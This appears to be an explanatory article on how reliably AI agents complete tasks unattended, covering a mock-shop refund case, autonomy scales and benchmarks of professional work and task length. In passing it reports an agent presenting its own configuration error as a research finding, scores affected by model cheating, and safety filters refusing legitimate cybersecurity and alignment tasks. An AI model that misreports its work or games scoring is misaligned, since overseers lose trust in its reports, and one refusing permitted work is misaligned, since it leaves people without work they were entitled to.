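# Reliability and ethics of AI agents that act without human involvement

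## Agents, tasks and degrees of autonomy

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal, choosing each action based on the results of the last one. A language model on its own only produces text. Once a programmer connects it to tools (a web browser, a company's database, a program that runs code), its output can book a flight, move money or rewrite a file. Companies and individuals now give agents whole tasks, sometimes without anyone approving the steps or checking the result before it takes effect.

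The word "agent" has been used in computer science since the 1970s, but a survey of the field, *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), found that it still has no agreed meaning. OpenAI's definition stresses that the system works independently on someone's behalf, while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stresses that the model directs its own process. The definition above is close to one by the programmer Simon Willison, which Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) quotes with approval. Anyone with access to the software can apply it by checking whether the loop is there. Agents have so far been used most for software engineering, which accounted for nearly half of the roughly one million tool calls Anthropic sampled from its business customers' systems. Customer service, sales and finance accounted for a few percent each.

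### One refund, step by step

Customer service is a better first example than programming because most readers know what a refund is. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a mock online shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, where a second language model plays the customers. Here is one of its cases, slightly simplified.

1. Goal: a customer writes that she wants to send back a water bottle and get her money back. The model already has the shop's written policy in its instructions.
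2. Plan: under that policy the agent must establish who the customer is before it does anything else, so identification comes first, then the order, then whether the order qualifies.
3. Tool call: the model outputs the name of a tool and the details to feed it, here a customer's name and postcode. The surrounding software runs the search.
4. Result: a customer number comes back, and the software adds it to the text that the model reads next.
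5. Next action: the model calls up the order, and what should follow depends on what it finds. A pending order calls for the cancellation tool and a delivered one for the return tool. This order has arrived, and the bottle cost $54.04. The agent lists the details, asks the customer for an explicit yes, and calls the return tool with the order number, the item and her credit card.
6. Stop: the run ends when the customer wants nothing more, when the agent passes her to a human colleague because its tools do not cover the request, or when it reaches a cap of 30 actions.

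The middle steps in this list repeat as often as the case requires. Everything in the list except the model's output comes from the scaffold, the software around the model that supplies tools, memory, permissions and stopping rules. In the mock shop, the scaffold consists of fifteen tools (seven of which can change the database), the policy text and the cap.

The tools' code enforces some of the shop's rules, and others are written only in the policy. If the model enters a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error and no money moves. The policy also requires the agent to wait for the customer's confirmation, but the code doesn't enforce this. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the policy by skipping the question and still leave the database in the state their grader checks for. Only the rules in code hold regardless of what the model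 outputs, so what an agent can do depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

A chatbot with no tools could explain the returns policy to the same customer but couldn't change her order. An agent is harder to distinguish from a workflow. *Building effective agents*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, distinguishes them by who decides the sequence of steps. In a workflow, a programmer sets the sequence in advance and the model carries out some of the steps, such as sorting incoming messages into refunds, technical problems and general questions. In an agent, the model chooses the steps as it goes. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks because they are more predictable, and warns that agents cost more and can compound their own errors.

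Shops should often handle refunds with a workflow, but a fixed path is awkward for requests like the full version of the water-bottle case. The customer also wants to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper ones. The shop's rules let her either return or exchange on one order, but not both, and she prefers whichever saves her more. The agent has to calculate both savings ($54.04 for the return, $41.64 for the exchange), tell her, and then make the return. A programmer could write a branch for this case, but would have to write another for the next unusual request.

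### Autonomy and capability

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to run without its user's involvement. Autonomy doesn't depend on capability, which is how well the agent performs. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if its designers make it ask before every action. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which depends on the range of tools the agent can use. In its example, an agent that runs all day in the background without supervision, but whose only tool is a calculator, has a lot of autonomy and very little agency.

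One view is that the developer decides how much autonomy an agent has. Anthropic instead describes autonomy as a property of a particular deployment, shaped by the model, the product and the user's habits. For example, its coding agent, Claude Code, asks for the user's approval before each action by default, but users can turn this off. Doing so gives the same model in the same product more autonomy, without any change by the developer. Both views seem partly right, since the developer sets the range of autonomy and the user chooses a level within it.

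Autonomy is harder to separate from capability in measurement. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent alone on a set of tasks, then adding help from a user, round by round, until it reaches a chosen score. The less help it needs, the higher its level. But a poor agent that a company runs with nobody watching would fail the unaided round and get a low level, even though its autonomy is as high as it could be by their own definition. The test is useful for the separate question of how much autonomy an agent *should* have.

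### Two scales

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) is a scheme for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk. It traces the grading of automation from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment through the levels of driving automation. For agents, it adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels, which are named after the user's role. The last column below applies each role to refunds, assuming the user is a shop clerk.

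| User's role | What the user does | What the design must include | Refunds at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (1) | Plans the work and calls on the agent for pieces of it | A user's command or approval before the agent acts | The clerk runs the case and has the agent look up the order |
| Collaborator (2) | Plans and works alongside the agent; can edit its work or take over at any time | Handover of control in both directions; a shared view of progress | The clerk writes to the customer while the agent compares prices |
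| Consultant (3) | Supplies expertise and preferences; can ask for changes but not take over | A way to gather fuller feedback than yes or no | The agent runs the case and asks the clerk what to offer instead of a refund |
| Approver (4) | Responds only when the agent is stuck or reaches a consequential action | Requests for approval, on conditions the user can set | The agent runs the case and asks the clerk to sign off refunds above $100 |
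| Observer (5) | Reads the logs; can shut the agent down and nothing else | An emergency off-switch | The agent issues the refund and the clerk can find it in the log |

A higher level on this scale is not necessarily more dangerous. Feng and colleagues note that when an agent needs only one easy click from its user to do something risky, the risk is much the same as if it needed no approval.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) instead bases its levels on how much of a program's course the model determines.

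| Level | What the model determines | Who controls what | Refunds at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | People control everything | The model words the reply |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | People set how each function works; the system sets when it runs | The model sorts the message into the refund queue |
| Tool call | How a function runs: which tool, with which details | People set what the program does; the system sets how | The model fills in the order number and item for one return |
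| Multi-step agent | Whether the program goes on, and with what step | People set which functions exist; the system sets which to use, when and how | The model runs the loop described above |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | The system controls everything | The model writes its own script to alter the order database |

The refund agent is a multi-step agent, one level below the top, because the shop's programmers wrote all of its tools.

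The agent's place on the scale of user roles depends on who counts as the user. For Feng and colleagues, the user is whoever makes the initial request, which here is the customer. She is an approver because she confirms the consequential action. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work. Its staff approve nothing and hear of a case only if the agent transfers it, so they are at most observers of refunds that go through without a transfer.

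If the shop drops the confirmation question, the agent moves up to the observer level on Feng and colleagues' scale but stays at the same level on Mitchell and colleagues' scale. Claude Code shows the opposite mismatch. It writes and runs new code, which makes it "fully autonomous", the top level on Mitchell and colleagues' scale. But in its default setting the user approves each action, which puts it at the lowest level on Feng and colleagues' scale.

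I do not think either scale is mistaken, and a deployer probably needs both. The user roles show whether anyone is in a position to object. The levels of program control measure how far the agent's actions can go beyond what its developers foresaw. Developers can inspect fifteen tools in advance, but not a script that does not exist yet.

### In, on and out of the loop

An older vocabulary sorts the same arrangements by when a person can intervene. A person is *in the loop* when the action waits for their decision, as when a clerk must approve each refund before it is paid. A person is *on the loop* when the action goes ahead by itself but they are watching and can stop it, like a supervisor with a live list of refunds and a stop button. People are *out of the loop* when nobody is watching in time to make a difference, as when the shop's accountant finds the mistakes at the end of the quarter,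 after the refunds have been paid.

The observer role can fall under either of the last two cases. A log and an off-switch put a person on the loop only if someone reads the log in time to stop the action, and the time available depends on the action. When a customer of the mock shop cancels a pending order, a refund to a gift card is immediate, but a refund by any other method takes five to seven business days. A supervisor might catch a wrong refund in those days but has almost no chance of catching one to a gift card. People also move between these positions, as experienced Claude Code users do when they stop approving each action and start watching and interrupting.

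### Three meanings of "without human involvement"

"Without human involvement" can mean that nobody approves the agent's steps, that nobody reviews the result before it takes effect, or that nobody chose the task. One of these can be true without the others. A programmer may let an agent work overnight without approving its steps, then read every line of its code before using it. Another may approve each command but never open the finished file. An agent that monitors a website for faults may start a repair that no one requested, but still submit it to an engineer for review. Outsiders often cannot tell these cases apart. Anthropic says that a person may later review the work of an agent that looks autonomous in the company's data.

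"Unattended operation" is a useful term for the first two meanings together. It means that no person approves steps or checks the result, from assignment to final effect. The term doesn't specify who chose the task, which need not be a person either. Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI agent, so even an agent at their lowest level of autonomy, under the constant direction of a second agent, may operate without any human involvement.

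For the shop's purposes, the refund agent is unattended even though the customer approves its actions. The customer can confirm what she wants, but she cannot confirm that the shop owes it to her, and she has a stake in the decision. She also may not know the rules well enough to protect herself. In one run that Yao and colleagues describe, the simulated customer wanted to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat, and explicitly agreed when the agent offered to exchange one item first. The shop's policy allowed only one exchange per order, so her approval did not prevent the agent from making the second exchange impossible.

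Agents that work in this way raise two questions. The first is whether people can rely on the results, for example how many refund requests out of a thousand end with the right sum in the right account, and whether the same request would end the same way tomorrow. The second is whether it is right to use such an agent at all, which a low error rate does not settle. A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses may be owed a hearing from a person, and somebody ought to answer for the mistake even if it is the only one that year. Conversely, an unreliable agent can be acceptable in a sealed test environment where its errors affect no one. The two questions are related, because the harm an agent is likely to do bears on whether anyone should deploy it. Mitchell and colleagues argue against full autonomy on the grounds that risks grow as people cede control.

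## How often agents complete professional work

Several groups have tested whether people can rely on agents by giving agents jobs that professionals have already done for pay and comparing the results. The best published scores range from 12% to 74%, so what each test asks for and how it counts success matter a great deal.

### The Remote Labor Index

The broadest test of paid work is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built with Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI developers. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After cleaning these samples and adding a few dozen projects from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, game development, product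 design and data analysis.

Each project consists of the brief, the files needed for the work, and the professional's deliverable, which serves as the standard. In one, the agent gets photographs of a set of earbuds and must produce a 3D model and five animations of the product's features. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on it. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

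Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to the client (tutoring), working in a team (project management) or waiting months for a result (improving a site's search ranking). They also left out work that judges could not easily inspect in a web browser, so the index leans towards things people can look at or listen to.

Three human judges compare the agent's deliverable with the professional's. Each decides whether it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote. Projects get no partial credit, so an animation with one missing scene can fail just as an empty file does.

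The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, which is weaker evidence than it sounds because nearly every deliverable failed. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also rechecked every deliverable marked as a success, which is a better safeguard. The human level on this test is below 100%, because a second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes do worse than the first.

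In the first round, in October 2025, the best agent was Manus, a commercial product, with an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. GPT-5's rate was 1.7%. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so they were cheaper than average. Nearly half the deliverables had quality problems, more than a third were incomplete, and 18% had corrupted files. In one typical failure, the agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. The successes were mostly sound editing, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

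Scores have risen quickly since then. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The previous best was 4.2%. Some accounts give 16.1% for Fable 5 because, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, judges had evaluated only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. Even if Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. The leaderboard on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page lists 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects.

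Scale AI publishes no margin of error. Opus 4.8 completed 20 projects, and a standard calculation gives a range of roughly 5% to 12% for its completion rate. Its lead over GPT-5.5, which completed 15, could easily be chance, but the rise from six projects to 38 is unlikely to be.

An even larger jump came in November. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's published comparisons, its new model, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3%, against about 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These figures deserve somewhat less weight than the July ones because they come from the company that sells the winning model and were reported on an analyst's blog. If they are right, the best agent now matches the professional on about 99 of the 240 projects.

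### Better models or better conditions

The agents in July worked under much better conditions than the first ones. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that models on the index's in-house scaffolds originally had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Scale AI says the original budget was $30 per project.

In July, the Center for AI Safety instead ran each model in its developer's own coding product, with an added tool that let the model see the screen, click and type. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project and a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, plus a powerful graphics processor if the task needed one. The budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per word of output. The Center also added a second agent as a critic, which opened the files and checked them against the brief as a demanding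 client would. The first agent revised its work until the critic approved it or the money ran out. The Center found that this improved results, because agents tend to overrate their own output.

This makes it hard to say how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is due to better models. To measure that, one would need to test an older model under the new conditions, and the July results don't include such a test. However, the index's developers told Brand and Burnham that they had already extended the time limit and installed more software before they tested Opus 4.5, and it still scored only about 4%. This suggests that more time and software aren't enough without a better model, although the critic and the larger budgets may have contributed a good deal to the later scores.

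Comparisons are safest between agents from the same round. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had the same budget and time. Fable 5 had three times the budget, so its score isn't strictly comparable with theirs. The Center gave Fable 5 more money because it would otherwise have hit the cap on too many projects. That seems fair for measuring what the model can do, but less fair for measuring what a client gets for $50.

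If Fable 5 spent its full $150 budget on every project, each acceptable deliverable would cost about $950, more than the average of $633 for a human to do a project. The actual cost is lower because most runs ended before reaching the cap. But both estimates for Fable 5 leave out the pay of whoever has to separate the 38 good deliverables from the 202 bad ones.

The July score is still a valid measure of agents working without a person, because the critic is software. But it describes a model together with a critic, a set of programs and a budget, so a company that deploys the same model without the rest should expect worse results.

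### Why other tests give different numbers

OpenAI's GDPval tests agents on work from 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to the US economy. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment or answering a question about a pension plan. Other experts compare the agent's work with a human professional's and choose the one they prefer, or call a tie. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won or tied 74% of comparisons.

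Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark tests agents on work in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The agent has to find what it needs in a file system that also contains duplicates and documents from unrelated projects. Another AI model then checks its answer against a list of facts. Opus 4.6 had the best score in February, at 30%.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released a newer test, GDPx, in November 2026. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance example in which a fund buys most of a snack company for $880 million and the agent must find the facts in about 2,000 files. The best agent passed 12% of the tasks.

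| Test | The work | What the agent has to go on | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | A brief and the files it needs | Judges rate the work at least as good as the professional's | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks, mostly research and writing | A prompt with all the relevant details | Experts prefer the agent's work or call a tie | 74% (February 2026) |
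| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law | A prompt and a cluttered file system | An AI grader finds the required facts | 30% (February 2026) |
| GDPx | Tasks in eleven fields, with an eight-hour limit | A simulated workplace with many files | The agent passes on a single attempt | 12% (November 2026) |

Agents' scores depend heavily on the field of work. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting but 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index at a medium one. Neither test gives partial credit, and both compare the agent with a human professional, so a difference in grading can't account for most of the gap. The reasoning setting probably can't either. Most GDPval tasks produce a text document or a spreadsheet, whereas the index's projects involve animations, floor plans and 3D models, which language models have always been worse at producing. The index's projects also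 take people about four times as long on average, but the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on its longer projects than on its shorter ones.

Results also vary by field within a single test. Tamindir, a Turkish technology site, reports in *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* that every model scored zero in law on the GDPx test, and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. SemiAnalysis blames safety filters for some failures in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Such refusals leave the work undone, but they don't show that a model lacks the skill to do it. Without those three fields, GPT-6 Astra overtakes Opus 5.5 for first place.

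Partial credit can nearly double an agent's score. Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional tasks, reports both the share of tasks fully passed and a mean score that includes partial credit. According to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own scaffold fully passed 24.0% of the tasks but had a mean score of 42.8%. Fable 5 fully passed 22.0% and had a mean score of 40.5%. GPT-5.5 in a different scaffold had a higher mean score, 45.8%, but passed slightly fewer tasks, so the choice of measure can change which agent ranks first. Most agents passed no tasks on the hardest tier. The full-pass rate is the relevant measure for unattended operation because nobody is there to finish a partly completed job.

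Agents' scores probably also depend on how much they have to find out for themselves. SemiAnalysis criticises GDPval for putting every necessary detail in the prompt, when gathering the details is a large part of most jobs. The much lower scores it reports on GDPx fit this criticism but don't prove it, because the GDPx tasks also differ in field and difficulty. The fourteen start-ups that wrote those tasks sell training data to AI companies, so they have some interest in showing where agents still fall short. Mercor's writers revised the APEX-Agents tasks to make them harder for models, and Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how far this moved the tasks from ordinary work.

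Most tests also let the agent hand in its work only once, with no chance to ask questions. This can make agents look worse than they would be in practice, because a human freelancer can usually show the client a draft and fix what the client dislikes. The July critic gave agents something like a second draft, but a critic has no access to what the client had in mind.

### From projects to whole jobs

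In a review for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, Brand and Burnham argue that even very high scores on the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents would not show that agents can take over whole jobs. Every task in these tests is well defined and arrives as a single prompt. An agent could therefore score 100% without working out what a client or manager wants, asking when it isn't sure, juggling several projects or remembering company policy, all of which most real jobs require. Brand and Burnham expect high-scoring agents to change professional work the way coding agents have changed programming, with people doing less of the execution and more planning, delegating and checking.

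Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave agents tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and held them to the same standard as employees. The best agents, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

In one failure, GPT-6 Astra was running a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Had it been working unattended, it would have passed this error on to whoever used the results next. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including these two, and found that none met the employee standard.

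This supports Epoch's argument, since Fable 5.2 also reportedly matched professionals on 41.3% of freelance projects. But the test is small, covers one unusual employer, and has a built-in bias towards failure. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If tasks are removed once agents can do them, the remaining tasks will always seem too hard for agents.

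Epoch's argument is weaker for freelance work, because a commission is often a self-contained project, as Brand and Burnham acknowledge. If an agent can produce the logo a client wanted, the client may not need to hire a designer, whatever else designers do. Mazeika and colleagues go further, arguing that an AI able to automate all current remote work would probably need general skills much like a person's, and could then learn new jobs as they appeared. That may be true of such an agent, but they also warn that an agent with a perfect score on the index could still do worse than people at the kinds of work the index leaves out. And the briefs in the index came from the professionals who had already done the projects, so someone had already worked out what the client wanted.

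OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. This looks more like clients combining tasks in new ways than like whole jobs disappearing. But the study provides little evidence about people who no longer get commissions, and both companies gain if AI and freelancing grow together.

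Overall, Epoch's argument seems right about most employees and only partly right about freelancers who sell finished pieces of work.

### A low level and a fast rise

The best agent, Fable 5.2, still fails on most of the projects in the index. If a company gave it all 240 and sent the results straight to clients, about 141 would fall short of the professional's standard. Some would be near misses, but the clients would have to find out which ones. The best score has doubled roughly every three months, but one more doubling would take it to 83%, and a second would exceed 100%. The remaining projects may be much harder than those already completed, and part of the past rise came from better test conditions.

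Sceptics can't fairly treat the low score as stable. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues wrote that most economically valuable remote work was "far beyond" the agents they had tested. A year later, the top score was more than sixteen times as high. Even if one distrusts the November figure and counts only the July one, the top score rose sixfold in about eight months.

An advocate can fairly cite this speed, and can add that clients can choose which freelance jobs to delegate. Even the weak agents of 2025 did well at separating vocals from a backing track and at simple data visualisations, so a studio that delegates only jobs like these should see a far higher success rate than the index's average. But the index has too few projects to estimate that rate precisely, because its 240 projects are spread over 23 fields, or about ten per field on average. An agent that completed all ten projects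 in a field could still fail about one in four similar jobs.

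## Whether success falls as tasks get longer

According to a common argument, agents will keep failing at long tasks even if they rarely make mistakes on short ones, because small errors add up. If this is right, companies could let agents do short tasks alone but would have to keep people involved in long ones.

### The compounding-error argument

The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who in March 2023 presented a slide with the title "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the ones before it.) LeCun's steps were these pieces of text, but the argument applies equally to the actions of an agent. It has three premises:

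1. Each step has some chance, e, of going wrong.
2. That chance is the same at every step, however the earlier steps went.
3. Nobody repairs an error, so a single one ruins the task.

If an agent has an independent probability e of making an error at each step, and any error makes the task fail, it completes a task of n steps with probability (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1% per step, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time.

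The same formula can also support optimism. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to calculate how many steps an agent can take before its chance of success drops to 50%. An agent with an error rate of 1% per step can take 69 steps, and one with an error rate of 0.1% can take 693. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step therefore makes tasks ten times as long feasible, even though the gain would look negligible on a test of short tasks.

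Repairing errors has the same effect as avoiding them. If the agent catches and fixes nine errors in ten, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected error, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. So the argument depends heavily on the third premise.

### Testing the premises

Few people would dispute the first premise. Sinha and colleagues tested the second by giving language models a simple task, keeping a running total. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to the total. The task requires no planning and no recall of facts from training, so any failure must come from carrying out the steps incorrectly.

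Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If it had kept up 99% accuracy, that chance would have been 86%. Accuracy per step fell as the run went on, so the second premise is false for these models, and a forecast based on the first few steps would overestimate success.

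Sinha and colleagues then edited the record of earlier turns to find out why. When they made every earlier answer correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so the length of the text causes part of the decline. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further. They call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after reading its own earlier mistakes. Very large models lost little accuracy from length alone, at least up to 100 turns, but they still showed self-conditioning. However, versions of Qwen3 that reason in writing before they answer showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

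Self-conditioning matters when a task can still be saved after an error, because the agent has to recover while it is unusually prone to new mistakes. It matters less to LeCun's argument, where one error already ruins the task and later errors make no difference.

Reasoning also let models take many more steps. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words that each model could add up in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. By the compounding formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. Real jobs can go wrong in many more ways than adding numbers can, so this is closer to an upper limit on the model's reliability than to a forecast for office tasks.

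The running-total test doesn't address the third premise, because Sinha and colleagues counted any mistake as a failure. Transcripts of software tasks provide some evidence against the premise. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that newer models adapt to their mistakes much better than older ones, which tended to repeat failed actions.

Whether an agent can repair an error also depends on the kind of error. In the mock shop, an agent that enters a wrong payment method can try again, but one that exchanges the first of two items too soon gets no warning and can't exchange the second. The compounding-error argument is strongest for mistakes that an agent can't notice when they happen or can't undo.

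### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Its suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from about one second to more than 20 hours.

METR first pays professionals to do the tasks against the clock and averages the successful times. (It uses a geometric mean, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt.) According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 29% of the tasks have no usable timings, so METR relies on an expert's estimate. Each agent then attempts each task several times, and software marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's results:

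P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve passes through 50% at t = h, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, though it is often mistaken for how long an agent can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a "two-hour" task in well under an hour. METR would treat 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as one long task, because 1,000 people could do them in parallel.

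The longest time horizon METR has published is for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which quotes METR's data file as of October 6, 2026, gives about 17.4 hours at a 50% success rate and 3.1 hours at 80%. The 50% figure could be anywhere from 8.5 to 55 hours, because only five tasks in the suite take people 16 hours or more. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. It has no dependable figure for newer leading models, in one case because the result depended on how it scored cheating.

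METR also measured these horizons on unusually tidy tasks, which are self-contained and have success criteria that software can check. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks. The people it timed came to each task without background knowledge, as a new freelancer would. An employee who knows the project would often be faster, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what that employee does in a day.

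### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simpler curve than METR's. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of human working time. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, this risk is called the hazard rate. If it is constant, success declines like a radioactive substance:

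S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the compounding-error formula with minutes in place of steps, and h is the agent's half-life. It would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's tasks has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Because the formula has only one adjustable number, it predicts that every agent's 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). Ord compared this with METR's data for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when he wrote. Its 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise.

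Claude Opus 4.5 was much further off. On METR's original suite its 50% horizon was 289 minutes, so the half-life model predicts 93 minutes at 80%. METR's estimate was 27. On the current suite, which has more long tasks, the gap is smaller but still there, as it is for five other models in the data that Metavert quotes:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon predicted by a constant hazard |
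|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 min (21–105) | 95 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 min (32–132) | 114 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 min (27–170) | 232 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 min (52–159) | 124 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 min (24–109) | 110 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) | 5.6 hours |

All six models fall short of the prediction, but in four of the six rows the prediction lies within the margin of error. The models also attempted the same tasks, so their results are weaker evidence than six independent tests would be.

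The 80% horizons also depend on the shape of METR's curve, which a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten. In a research note, METR (2026) altered the results for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. METR also found that other reasonable curves raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%. But doubling the 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the original suite gives only 54 minutes, well short of the 93 that a constant hazard rate would imply. It is therefore probably wrong to assume a single constant hazard rate for all tasks.

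### Whether the risk falls during a task

One explanation for the low 80% horizons is that an agent's risk of failure, or hazard, is highest early in a task and falls as it continues. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which a parameter, k, shows whether the hazard falls (below 1) or rises (above 1) during a task. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. He took the lower value for people as a sign that they are better at correcting their errors. Hamilton's results persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the assumption that the hazard is constant.

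But the same pattern can appear even when the hazard is constant on every task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and ten hours on the other half. It will succeed on about 25% of the ten-hour tasks, and nearly all of those successes will come from the easier half. On 20-hour tasks it will succeed about 12.5% of the time. That is twice the 6.25% (25% squared) expected if all tasks had the same constant hazard, so the hazard appears to fall as the agent works.

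Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curves Hamilton and Ord relied on are compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or even rises within each task, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

Tasks of similar length seem to differ a lot in how often GPT-5 succeeds at them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is around its 50% horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, all six attempts at a task would have had the same result only about 3% of the time. A 50% horizon is therefore closer to meaning that a model can do half of the tasks of that length than that it has an even chance at each one.

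Repeated attempts can distinguish between the explanations. If the hazard is constant, passing a one-hour task twice is as hard as passing a comparable two-hour task once. If the hazard falls during a task, passing the one-hour task twice is harder, because the agent has to get through the riskier early stretch twice. Zhao made this comparison with METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models on the original suite, the results suggest a rising hazard.

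But on the newer suite, this last result disappears when the analysis includes only tasks with actual human timings. Zhao also must assume that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which nobody can check from this data. And an apparently rising hazard might only mean that difficulty for agents grows faster than human time. So it remains unclear whether agents become more or less error-prone as they work, but Hamilton's fits are not good evidence that they become less error-prone.

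### From 80% to 99%

A company that lets an agent issue refunds unattended would probably want it to succeed far more than 80% of the time. If the company calculated a 99% horizon from the published figures, the result would depend almost entirely on which curve it chose.

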